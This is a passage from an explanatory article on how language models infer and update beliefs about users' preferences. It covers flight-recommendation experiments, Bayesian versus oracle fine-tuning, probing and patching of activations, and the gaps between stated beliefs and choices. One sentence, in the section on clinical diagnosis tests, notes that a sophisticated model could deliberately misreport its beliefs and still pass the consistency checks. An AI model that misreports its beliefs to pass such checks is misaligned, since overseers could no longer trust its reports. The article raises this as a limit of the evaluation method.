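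$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \theta_k\,\phi_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the weight for feature *k* and $\phi_k$ is the flight's value on it. The traveller always picks the flight with the highest score. Four features with five possible weights give 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues left out the traveller who doesn't care about anything, so there are 624 possible travellers.

The exact program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 travellers the same probability. After each choice, it applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for travellers who would have made that choice and 0 for those who would not, which eliminates the second group. It then averages the weights of the remaining travellers and recommends the flight that scores highest under those averages.

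In a smaller version of the task, only price and duration matter, and there are three possible travellers. The thrifty one has weights of −1 for price and 0 for duration, the hurried one has 0 and −1, and the balanced one has −1 and −1. The table gives each traveller's score for the flights in the first two rounds. The last column uses the average weights at the start of each round.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Thrifty | Hurried | Balanced | Average weights |
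|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one: A | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.60 |
| Round one: B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.47 |
| Round one: C | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1.00 |
| Round two: D | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.60 |
| Round two: E | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.70 |
| Round two: F | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −1.20 |

In round one the average weights are −0.67 for both features, so the assistant recommends B. Suppose the traveller picks B. A thrifty traveller would have picked A, so the probability of that hypothesis drops to zero and the other two rise to one half each. The average weights become −0.5 for price and −1 for duration, so in round two the assistant recommends D. This is the best recommendation given what the assistant knows, but it is right only if the traveller is balanced, since a hurried traveller would pick E.

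Another system could in principle be more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant, although Qiu and colleagues treat the assistant's accuracy as the upper limit. The assistant averages the weights, which maximises the traveller's expected score, but the test counts how often the recommendation matches the traveller's choice. If three sets of weights are equally likely, and two narrowly favour one flight while the third strongly favours another, the assistant may recommend the second flight although the traveller is more likely to choose the first.

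### How little untrained models learned

After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without giving it feedback. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | Accuracy after round one | Accuracy after round five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36% | 38% |
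| Llama 3, 70 billion | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models plateaued after a single choice. *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, an earlier account of the experiment that covered only the Gemma 2 family, reported the same plateau. The larger Llama was a clear exception. It gained 13 points over the last four rounds, compared with 23 for the Bayesian Assistant, and ended well ahead of the human participants.

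The human figures come from 720 participants, who each played the assistant for one of 48 simulated travellers. When a traveller's choices fitted several explanations, participants tended to use a simple rule, such as recommending the cheapest flight. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe the untrained models as using similarly simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption is sensible for real customers but useless here, because equal numbers of simulated travellers prefer cheap and expensive flights. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma was indeed less accurate for travellers whose preference weights were further from its prior.

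Changing the prompt made little difference to this Gemma model. Its final accuracy was 39% when it reasoned step by step before answering and 36% when the flights appeared as plain numbers. It was still 37% with thirty rounds instead of five, so the plateau was not simply due to slow learning. By contrast, the larger models in the film-rating test by Samanta and colleagues kept growing more confident in the user's true type as ratings came in.

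A flat score also doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about the traveller. Qiu and colleagues put the Bayesian Assistant's own probabilities for the traveller's preferences into Gemma's prompt, which left the model only the task of picking the flight that suited them. Its accuracy was 38%. A model this poor at turning known preferences into a recommendation would score about 37% even if it updated perfectly. (A separate program that computed recommendations from Gemma's stated beliefs did better than Gemma did.)

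All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. The closest reuse of the task on other models is in *Value of Information* by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026). They showed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash five past choices among flights with eight features, and let the models ask questions before predicting a sixth. They did not track accuracy from round to round, so their results don't show whether these models plateau. When the prompt supplied the likelihoods, the reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested in 2026 made almost exact Bayesian updates. Those models would probably do far better than Gemma 2 if the prompt explained how travellers score flights, but the original prompt says only that the traveller has fixed preferences and that the assistant must figure them out.

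### Two teachers

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each of the 624 travellers. Fine-tuning works like pretraining. It adjusts a model's parameters to make the assistant's reply in each example more probable, given the conversation before it.

In oracle teaching, the assistant in the examples always recommends the flight the traveller then chooses, as though it already knew their preferences. In Bayesian teaching, the examples contain the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its wrong early guesses. For a hurried traveller in round two of the small example, the oracle would recommend E and the Bayesian Assistant would recommend D.

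| Model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion: round one | 37% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion: round five | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion: round one | 36% | 48% | 57% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion: round five | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion: round one | 37% | 43% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion: round five | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Both methods ended the plateau, but Bayesian teaching was better by 13 to 15 points in every family. After one choice, the Gemma and Llama models trained this way scored within a point of the Bayesian Assistant's 58%. After five choices they were five or six points behind it, so their remaining errors came mainly from combining several choices. The training conversations used different flights but included every kind of traveller in the test, so these scores do not show how the models would handle unfamiliar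 preferences.

The trained models also responded to how informative each choice was. A choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals more about price than a choice between flights that differ in everything. Untrained Gemma was no more accurate after informative choices than after uninformative ones, but both trained versions were, and the one trained with Bayesian teaching benefited more. However, when the evidence was strongest, the probability it gave to the traveller's true preferences no longer rose as much as the Bayesian Assistant's, which suggests that it still updated too little in those cases.

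Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested the same Gemma models again. The one with Bayesian teaching gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the one with oracle teaching did so 69% of the time. Shuffling the order of the first four rounds did not significantly change either figure, as it should not when preferences are fixed. Replacing one of the traveller's choices with a random one made no significant difference either, but replacing three did. (Most of their study concerns what the training changed inside the models.)

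### Why guesses can teach better than answers

It is surprising that training on the right answers works less well than training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses, because in theory the right answers contain everything a model needs. All 624 travellers appear equally often in the training set, so among conversations with the same history, their true choices occur, on average, with the frequencies that Bayes' rule predicts. Fine-tuning uses the log score, a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, oracle teaching would lead to the correct probability for every flight.

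With limited data, the oracle's replies are a noisy training signal. In round two of the small example, the traveller's choice so far fits two possible travellers equally well, so the oracle replies D in half of the conversations and E in the other half, and nothing in the prompt indicates which. The Bayesian Assistant always replies D to that history, so a model can learn its reply from far fewer examples. The noise matters even when one flight is more likely than the other. If the odds are 60 to 40 and the training set contains ten such conversations, there is a 17% chance that the oracle replies with the less likely flight in most of them.

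Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that copying the Bayesian Assistant's guesses teaches a model to maintain uncertainty and update its beliefs. To support this, they used Gemma to test two less interesting explanations.

The researchers tested one possible explanation, that wrong answers of any kind help by keeping the model from overfitting its training data. They altered the oracle so that 40% of its recommendations were randomly chosen wrong flights, roughly matching the Bayesian Assistant's error rate. Final accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for the unaltered oracle, so random errors do not help.

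This control also supports the explanation based on noise. Suppose the traveller will choose a certain flight with probability *p*. The altered oracle recommends that flight with probability

$$0.6\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.4\,p,$$

because it gives the traveller's choice 60% of the time and each of the other two flights 20% of the time. This rises with *p*, so the traveller's most probable choice is still the altered oracle's most common reply. With unlimited data, a model trained on the altered oracle would make the same recommendations as one trained on the original. The drop of 16 points must come from having too few examples to average out the extra noise, or from the way the training used them. On the other side, Qiu and colleagues report that training on more examples brought no significant improvement, which is not what one would expect if noise were the whole story.

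They also tested the explanation that the Bayesian Assistant passes on a correct prior, since its equal probabilities match how the experiment generated travellers. They retrained Gemma on the recommendations of Bayesian Assistants with other priors. Final accuracy was 76% with equal probabilities, 71% with a prior taken from Gemma itself, and 66% with a prior that leaned the opposite way from Gemma's. A correct prior therefore accounts for part of the benefit, but even the 66% was higher than the accuracy from oracle teaching.

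Neither control used a teacher that was as predictable as the Bayesian Assistant but not Bayesian, such as a program that always recommends the flight most similar to the traveller's latest choice. If a model learned from this program just as easily but recommended flights less accurately, the benefit would have to come from the Bayesian content of the guesses. Another useful test would replace the oracle's single answer with the correct probability of each choice, which would remove the noise and keep the uncertainty.

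Adding the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs to the examples helped slightly. Gemma reached 78% when trained on both the recommendations and the set of preferences the assistant rated most probable. Training on the preferences alone gave only 55%, which fits the earlier finding that Gemma could not turn preferences into recommendations.

Bayesian teaching rewards a model for being certain of D whether D is slightly or overwhelmingly better than E, because the Bayesian Assistant's reply is D in both cases. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the trained models put more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian calculation did. The probabilities were still informative. The evenness of the model's probabilities across the three flights had a correlation of 0.61 with the evenness of the Bayesian Assistant's, compared with 0.30 after oracle teaching. When the model with Bayesian teaching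 was wrong, it gave an average of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. Rescaling could probably correct these probabilities, but a designer should not use them uncorrected to decide whether an assistant is sure enough to act.

### Transfer to hotels and shopping

Most assistants will face preferences that no program can list, so the practical value of Bayesian teaching depends on whether it carries over to other tasks. Qiu and colleagues took the models trained on four-feature flights and tested them on three kinds of new task. In one, the flights had two to eight features, including some absent from training, such as the number of bags. The models' accuracy relative to the Bayesian Assistant fell only moderately as features were added, and the models trained with Bayesian teaching kept their lead.

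The other two tasks were hotel recommendation and web shopping. Each hotel had a distance to the centre, a price, a rating and amenities. The shopping task used real product descriptions in 100 categories, and each simulated shopper had a few goals, such as finding a shirt that was machine washable or came in size XL. No exact Bayesian program exists for the shopping task, so the last column shows models fine-tuned directly on shopping conversations.

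| Task and model | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian Assistant) |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (trained on shopping) |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

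Shopping is a better test of transfer than hotels, because the simulated guests score hotels in the same way as the travellers score flights. In shopping, the advantage over oracle teaching was smaller, and for Qwen it was not statistically significant.

In the shopping task, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 46% after the first round to 54% after the last, while Gemma with Bayesian teaching rose from 59% to 73%. The trained model already had 13 points of its final 19-point lead after the shopper's first choice. It may have learned more from that choice, or it may just have become better at matching products to preferences. Measuring accuracy before any choice would help separate these explanations. The trained model's larger gain over the next four rounds (14 points against 8) is better evidence that it had learned to accumulate information across choices.

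Even the shopping task is far from open-ended goal inference. The assistant only picks one of three products, so it never has to propose a goal. The shopper's goals stay the same, and the assistant sees the correct answer after each recommendation. Its only evidence is the shopper's choices, whereas a person talking to an assistant also gives reasons, changes the subject and leaves things out. The test scores only the recommendation, so a model could do well while assigning badly calibrated probabilities to the shopper's goals. The results show that a model can learn to use a series of choices better in a format it has practised, and that the improvement carries over when the product changes.

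### Five hundred real travellers

Simulated travellers always follow their preferences. To see what happens when people don't, Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to rate their preferences for the four flight features and then choose one flight from each of five sets of three.

The untrained models did well from the start because real preferences are predictable. Most participants, for instance, wanted cheaper flights. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the simulated travellers to the preferences that people had stated, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. But only the trained models improved from round to round. Those with Bayesian teaching consistently beat those with oracle teaching, but they beat the untrained models in only some model families.

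All the accuracies were well below those reached with simulated travellers. The participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, although they were asked to be consistent. Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes, because the calculation assumes that people add up separate weighted scores for each feature. Someone who accepts any price below $500 and nothing above it would look inconsistent.

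The models with Bayesian teaching also predicted people's choices better than the Bayesian Assistant that taught them. The small example shows why. Suppose a hurried traveller misreads the times in round one and picks A. Only a thrifty traveller would pick A deliberately, so the Bayesian Assistant becomes certain the traveller is thrifty. If the traveller then picks E, which a thrifty traveller never would, every hypothesis has been ruled out and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. A trained language model only approximates the Assistant's recommendations, and such contradictions seem to disrupt it less. In simulations where 10% to 60% of choices went against the traveller's preferences, the Gemma model with Bayesian teaching was again more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant.

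This result shows an advantage over a program with the wrong likelihood, not over Bayesian inference in general. Suppose the program assumed that people pick the flight that suits them 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. After the mistaken choice of A, it would assign the thrifty traveller a probability of 0.80 instead of 1. After E, it would assign 0.47 each to thrifty and hurried and 0.06 to balanced, and further choices would soon identify the traveller's type. A fair comparison would use a program like this, with a prior based on what people really want. Qiu and colleagues trained their models only on travellers who never erred, and a Bayesian Assistant that allowed for errors might also produce better training examples for a model that will serve people.

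### Training on written beliefs

A model trained only to copy recommendations has to infer the teacher's beliefs. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) include those beliefs in the training examples. Their teacher is a small Bayesian program that also chooses its own questions, picking whichever should reduce its uncertainty most. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to copy either the program's actions alone or its beliefs followed by its actions.

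The task closest to goal inference is film recommendation. A simulated user has hidden weights for eight film attributes. The model asks the user ten times which of two films they prefer, then recommends one of 40 films the user hasn't seen. In the version with beliefs, the model first writes its estimate of each weight, and it writes a score for every film before recommending one.

| Assistant | Recommends the user's best film |
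|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 3.2% |
| Trained on actions | 8.5% |
| Trained on beliefs and actions | 34.5% |
| Bayesian teacher | 41.0% |

The model trained on actions asked reasonable questions but could not use the answers. Giving it the teacher's questions hardly helped. When a Bayesian program made the recommendation from the model's questions and the answers it received, the program recovered much of the teacher's success. Gemma had a similar difficulty with flights, where knowing the preferences was not enough to choose well. Writing out the beliefs breaks the decision into smaller steps, and the model almost always recommended the film it had scored highest.

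Li and colleagues also found that a more exact teacher can produce a worse student. In another task, the model queries hidden logic circuits and then states how they behave. An approximate and an exact Bayesian teacher both solved every case, but a model trained on the approximate teacher's actions solved 92%, while one trained on the exact teacher's actions solved 64%. The researchers suspect that the exact teacher broke ties between equally good questions in a way that made its examples harder to predict. If so, predictability matters here as well as correctness, as it may in the comparison between Bayesian and oracle teaching. Li and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so some of the difference could be chance. When the teacher was instead Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model, the model trained on its actions solved almost none of the circuits.

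Unlike Qiu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no transfer. They used three tasks, the third of which was a word-guessing game, and trained a model on each pair before testing it on the remaining one. The model did no better than before training, and in one case it did worse. These tasks differ in what is hidden, what the model may ask and how it must answer, whereas the flight, hotel and product tasks were all choices among three options with feedback. The transfer that Qiu and colleagues observed may depend on this shared format, so it is hard to know how a model trained on flights would handle a conversation on a topic such as a kitchen renovation.

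### Rewards based on the evidence

Reinforcement learning is another way to train updating, because a model can try its own actions and receive a reward for each. *ECHO* (2026) points out that the usual reward, given for the final outcome, does not identify which actions reduced the agent's uncertainty. *ECHO* instead credits each turn according to how much it improves a belief about the hidden quantity.

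Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, base the reward on the exact posterior. In one of their tasks, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. After it lifts two of four cups without finding the cylinder, each remaining cup has a one-half probability of hiding it. An agent that guesses now will be right half the time, and an outcome reward will reinforce the guess whenever it is right. Their method rewards the guess with about −7, whichever cup holds the cylinder, and lifting another cup with about 0. The outcome reward has the same defect as oracle teaching, since it depends on a fact the agent could not have known.

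They trained three models that take both images and text, and tested them on three sets of tasks, two of which were absent from training. The new reward improved accuracy in all nine combinations of model and task set, by 17.1% on average. After training with the outcome reward, the models were less accurate on average than before.

Before each action, the agents wrote down which answers were still possible. Training changed how they acted on these lists, but it did not make the agents consistently better at updating, as the lists were not consistently more accurate over all turns. When the evidence was insufficient and an agent's own list still held several answers, the untrained agents answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, compared with 0.1% to 2.2% after training. The reward in the main experiments scored only the action. A variant also scored the written list against the exact posterior,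 but Sin and colleagues found that scoring the action was enough.

The simulator computes the posterior by listing every possible answer and removing those that the evidence contradicts. A designer can list every possibility for cups and for 624 travellers, but not for everything a person might want. Training for open-ended goals would have to rely either on transfer from tasks like these or on records of what people turned out to want, which would be as noisy as an oracle's answers.

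## Whether stated beliefs, internal beliefs and choices agree

An assistant's belief about what a person wants can mean the probability it writes when asked, the probability a researcher can decode from its internal state, or the probability that would explain its choices. Suppose an assistant writes that a traveller has a 60% chance of wanting cheap flights, a decoder reads 90% from its internal state, and the assistant then recommends an expensive flight. A designer who saw only the recommendation might try to improve how the assistant updates its beliefs, although the fault may be in how it turns beliefs into choices.

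Choices are the hardest of the three to interpret, because they depend on how bad each mistake would be as well as on beliefs. If wrongly recommending a cheap flight is three times as bad as wrongly recommending a fast one, the assistant should recommend the cheap flight only when it is more than 75% sure that flight is the right one. Recommending the cheap flight then shows only that the assistant's probability is above 75%, and it shows even less if nobody knows how bad each mistake would be.

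### Decoding a belief and changing it

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each activation a weight, and *b* is a constant. To build a probe for "wants cheap flights", a researcher runs the model on many conversations in which the traveller's preference is known, then adjusts *w* and *b*, leaving the model unchanged, until *p* predicts the preference well. The researcher then tests the probe on new conversations.

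Researchers keep the formula simple because a more powerful decoder might do the inference itself. The activations also record the traveller's past choices, and a large enough network could infer the preference from them even if the model never had. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses a different problem with probes. The researchers had models read long sequences of symbols from a process with a hidden state, and used probes to decode the probability of each state. A model that predicts the next symbol well must encode something about the hidden state anyway, so the researchers checked whether the probes recovered more information than the predictions alone contain.

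Even a good probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. If a prompt includes the time of day, a probe can probably read the time from the activations, but the assistant's recommendations may not depend on it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the choice changes. One method, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations. Another, patching, partly replaces them:

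$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha v$$

where *v* is a typical set of activations for the belief that the researcher wants to inject, and α sets the strength. Injecting random numbers of the same overall size shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker

Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes and patching on the flight recommendation models. They set out four requirements: a model should act as a Bayesian would, represent the right beliefs, use them, and compute its choice from them correctly. The table gives their October 2026 results for Gemma-2 9B.

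| Requirement | Measure | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Represents | Distance of the decoded belief from the Bayesian Assistant's (0 is a perfect match) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Uses | Balanced accuracy after injecting a belief (0.5 if the model never changes its answer) | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Computes | Gain in agreement when an exact program chooses from the decoded belief | 0.09 | 0.02 |

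For the second requirement, the probes estimated the probability of each of the five possible weights for each flight feature. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Equal probabilities for all five weights would score 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes did hardly better than this on the untrained Gemma, so it seems to have formed little belief about the traveller, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. Its poor recommendations therefore probably weren't due only to trouble in choosing a flight.

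Probes could decode the beliefs in the trained models from about layer 15 of 42 onward. However, when a decoded belief was closer to the Bayesian Assistant's, the model's probabilities for the three flights were no closer to the Assistant's. The probes alone therefore couldn't show that the beliefs affected those probabilities.

To inject a belief, such as that the traveller likes long flights, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant held that belief most strongly. They mixed this average into the model's activations in equal parts, across eight layers and 33 tokens, starting at the traveller's latest feedback. They also gave the Bayesian Assistant the new belief, which changed its recommendation in 31% to 38% of conversations. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model switched to the same flight when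 the Bayesian Assistant switched and how often it kept its answer when the Bayesian Assistant kept its own.

The model with Bayesian teaching scored 0.77, which shows that it used the injected belief, though not every time. Injecting random numbers hardly changed its answers. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but injecting a new one there had no useful effect. The model with oracle teaching scored 0.52, which suggests that it barely used its beliefs. But the researchers chose the layers, tokens and injection strength to suit the model with Bayesian teaching, so they may have missed beliefs that the model with oracle teaching used elsewhere.

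They also swapped beliefs between the models. Giving the model without Bayesian teaching the other model's beliefs raised its score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs helped, but the two models must also differ in how they turn beliefs into recommendations.

### What "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" means

The last requirement separates errors in the belief from errors in the choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues passed the belief decoded from each model to a program that chose a flight by the Bayesian Assistant's own rule. With Bayesian teaching, the program agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 86% of the time and the model 84%, so the model lost only two points between belief and recommendation. The other 14 points came from errors in the belief or in the probe's reading of it. The paper's title refers to this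 result when it describes models as "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow". After oracle teaching, the program reached 78% and the model 69%, so more of the error came from the choice than with Bayesian teaching.

I think the 0.02 is weaker evidence than the title implies. A linear probe gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations, so a better decoder might find more accurate beliefs that the model fails to use. The probes were also trained on the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities, so they may correct some of a model's errors. For instance, if a model always overstated its confidence by the same factor, a probe could learn to scale that confidence down.

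The belief is also spread widely through the model, so a designer could not read its current posterior from any single place. In preliminary tests, injecting a belief at the feedback and the next 32 tokens produced 82% of the required switches, but stopping after four tokens produced only 24%. Another experiment blocked parts of the model's access to earlier text. Its agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when it could use only what it would need to update round by round, and to 0.68 when it could gather all the past choices at the end. The model seems closer to the second procedure, but neither fully describes it.

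The results also vary by model family. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, with gains of 0.03 and 0.10 from the exact program, but injecting beliefs had a weaker effect. For Qwen 2.5 7B, injection barely worked, and the gain was 0.07 after Bayesian teaching and 0.06 after oracle teaching, so the title's claim is doubtful for Qwen. All the models learned a single, highly structured task, in which an exact program could supply both the training examples and the beliefs for the probes.

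### Observation, belief and action in games

Models without special training may lose information both when they form beliefs from observations and when they act on those beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (May 2026) looked for both kinds of loss in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played simplified poker, The Chameleon (a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word), and a repeated game in which two players choose A or B at the same time. Each game has a hidden fact, such as the opponent's strategy or card, that the researchers knew and could train probes to predict.

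The beliefs that probes decoded from the models' activations were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. An equally simple predictor trained on the game's history instead of the activations did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, which supports the view that the models had done some of the inference. Still, comparing decoded with stated beliefs favours the probes, because they learned from thousands of games with known answers, while the models had no such practice in stating their beliefs. Decoded beliefs are also not always more accurate, since *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes "Mostly Not".

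The decoded beliefs were also less accurate when the opponent's strategies were more complex. When the models had to match an opponent's actions to one of two strategies, the probes for the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time. When the strategies also depended on whether a round was "red" or "blue", accuracy fell below 65%.

To measure updating, the researchers told the models how each type of opponent plays. In one prompt, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%, so each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. In the early rounds, the beliefs decoded from Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount (an update slope near 1). In later rounds, the slope fell below 1. The correlation between actual and correct changes (the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient) had fallen to less than half its starting value by round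 10.

The probes may contribute to this decline, because the slope depends on both the model and the probe. But the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which involve no probe, showed a similar decline. The decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude, which reasoned before answering. Llama may also retain some of the opponent's actions better than others. By round 15, the first and latest actions were the easiest to decode from its activations, and those in the middle were the hardest.

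The gap between belief and action looks larger. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 100, Llama 3.1 70B scored about 34. A program that chose the best action given Llama's decoded belief would have scored about 97. Across the three models, such a program would have outscored the model in about 95% of games. Some of those gains are tiny, because a model loses a little if it gives the worse action even a 1% chance. But the result held when the researchers counted only the model's most probable action.

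A failure to use beliefs doesn't explain all of this gap. The payoffs were random, and with two actions for each player, there is a one-half chance that one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's printed example, B always has a higher payoff than A, so a model that chooses A has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever it believes about the opponent. The models also favoured certain letters. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was better, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. Swapping the order of the actions didn't remove the preference for A.

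Steering gives more direct evidence about whether the models use their beliefs when they act. In the repeated game, steering the activations towards a different opponent strategy moved the models' play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

The gap between stated beliefs and choices is smaller in newer models. The researchers compared GPT-5.4 mini with a program that chose the best action given the model's stated belief. The program would have earned more than the model in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Assistants usually have more than three possible actions, so the small gap in two-action games offers limited reassurance about them.

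### Stated beliefs and choices in the laboratory and the clinic

Stated beliefs and choices agreed much better in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (September 2026). Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments to find the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions. The researchers measured stated beliefs from the models' written reasoning rather than by asking for probabilities. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning and estimated how strongly the models believed that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. The researchers compared these estimates with beliefs inferred from how often each ingredient appeared in the chosen batch.

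The two had a correlation of 0.76 across 13,484 passages of reasoning. Some of the agreement may arise because the reasoning often names the final choices, but GPT-5-mini wasn't simply copying them, since in 35% of batches an ingredient with the highest estimated belief was not among them. Agreement is also easier here than in the games, because the models wrote their reasoning immediately before choosing. In the games, the researchers asked for beliefs and actions in separate prompts, and the open models answered without written reasoning.

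The stated beliefs were not accurate, even though they agreed with the models' choices. Measured against which ingredients were actually good, they had a calibration error of about 0.29 and separated good ingredients from bad ones only modestly well. The overconfidence could come from the models or from how GPT-5-mini interpreted their words.

Both kinds of belief also over-reacted to new data. One test uses the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs should, on average, move exactly as much as their uncertainty falls:

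$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \lVert \pi_t - \pi_{t-1} \rVert^2\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}[u_{\text{start}} - u_{\text{end}}], \qquad u = 1 - \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

Here π is the set of probabilities and *u* is the uncertainty. In the earlier flight example, a belief of 0.60 would become either 0.82 or 0.33 after the next choice, and both sides of this equation come to about 0.12. If a model's beliefs swing back and forth without settling, the left side, which measures movement, is too large. The biochemical models' beliefs moved too much at every step, even after a correction for noise in the estimates. They moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones.

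The over-updating in the laboratory task may not contradict the under-updating in games, because the evidence was different. In the games, the models received many similar observations with known likelihoods. In the laboratory task, they began with general chemical knowledge and then saw a few noisy results. The same model could plausibly give too much weight to the first surprising results and too little to a familiar result that has been repeated many times.

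The models' choices also only partly matched their stated intentions. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning passages and picked the ingredients they had named for exploration. Yet their batches stayed close to combinations they had already tested, and a stronger stated intention to explore did not make the choices more novel. A designer who saw only the batches might conclude that the models had not intended to explore, when they were actually bad at finding informative experiments.

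Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' stated beliefs agree with their choices, without examining the models' internals or assuming their goals. The models read a patient's details and, in separate conversations, stated the probability of an illness and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the illness, the choice should not help predict whether the patient is ill. For example, among patients to whom the model gives a 60% probability, those it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than those it doesn't.

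In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the model's choices added information about the illness beyond its stated probability. Adding the choice reduced the prediction error by an average of only 5% to 6% for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Part of this improvement may be due to noise, because two noisy readings of the same belief predict better than one. The choices mostly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, which Yamin and colleagues also required.

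They emphasise that a model can pass both tests without holding the belief it states, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its belief. Models that did well on these tests also did not necessarily give coherent probabilities.

A designer may not be able to predict when a model will act, even from a stated probability that contains all the relevant information. Smolin and Wilder estimated the probability at which each model switches from one action to the other. In weaker models, this threshold moved when the researchers described the same decision in different words, but it moved little in the strongest models.

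### Which belief a designer should read

Stated probabilities are usually the most practical choice for a posterior over goals, because they are available from closed models and can cover a goal the person has only just mentioned. A probe requires access to the activations and many examples of people whose goals are known, so it suits a fixed question, such as whether a traveller cares more about price or speed, much better than an open-ended list of goals. If both are available, the better one is whichever predicts new users' goals more accurately. Stated probabilities still need to be calibrated against what people wanted, because they can agree with the model's own choices and still be inaccurate.

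To predict what an assistant will do, a designer should observe its choices in the situations it will face, varying the wording, order and labels of the options. A strong model's stated probabilities are a useful guide to its choices, but stated probabilities would not have revealed Llama's tendency to choose the letter A.

Decoded beliefs are most useful for finding the cause of a bad decision. If an exact program makes much better choices from the decoded belief than the model does, as it did after oracle teaching, the designer should work on the step from belief to choice. If the program does no better, the belief probably needs improving first, though the probe may have missed something. To find out whether a belief drives the assistant's decisions, the designer has to change the belief and check whether the decisions change too.

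## Effects on asking questions and deciding when to act

An assistant uses its probabilities to decide whether to ask a question or act, and to choose which question to ask. Choosing a question only requires ranking the candidates, so moderate errors often do no harm. Deciding whether to act depends on the probability of the most likely goal, which a miscalibrated model can get wrong even if it ranks every goal correctly.

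### Expected information gain

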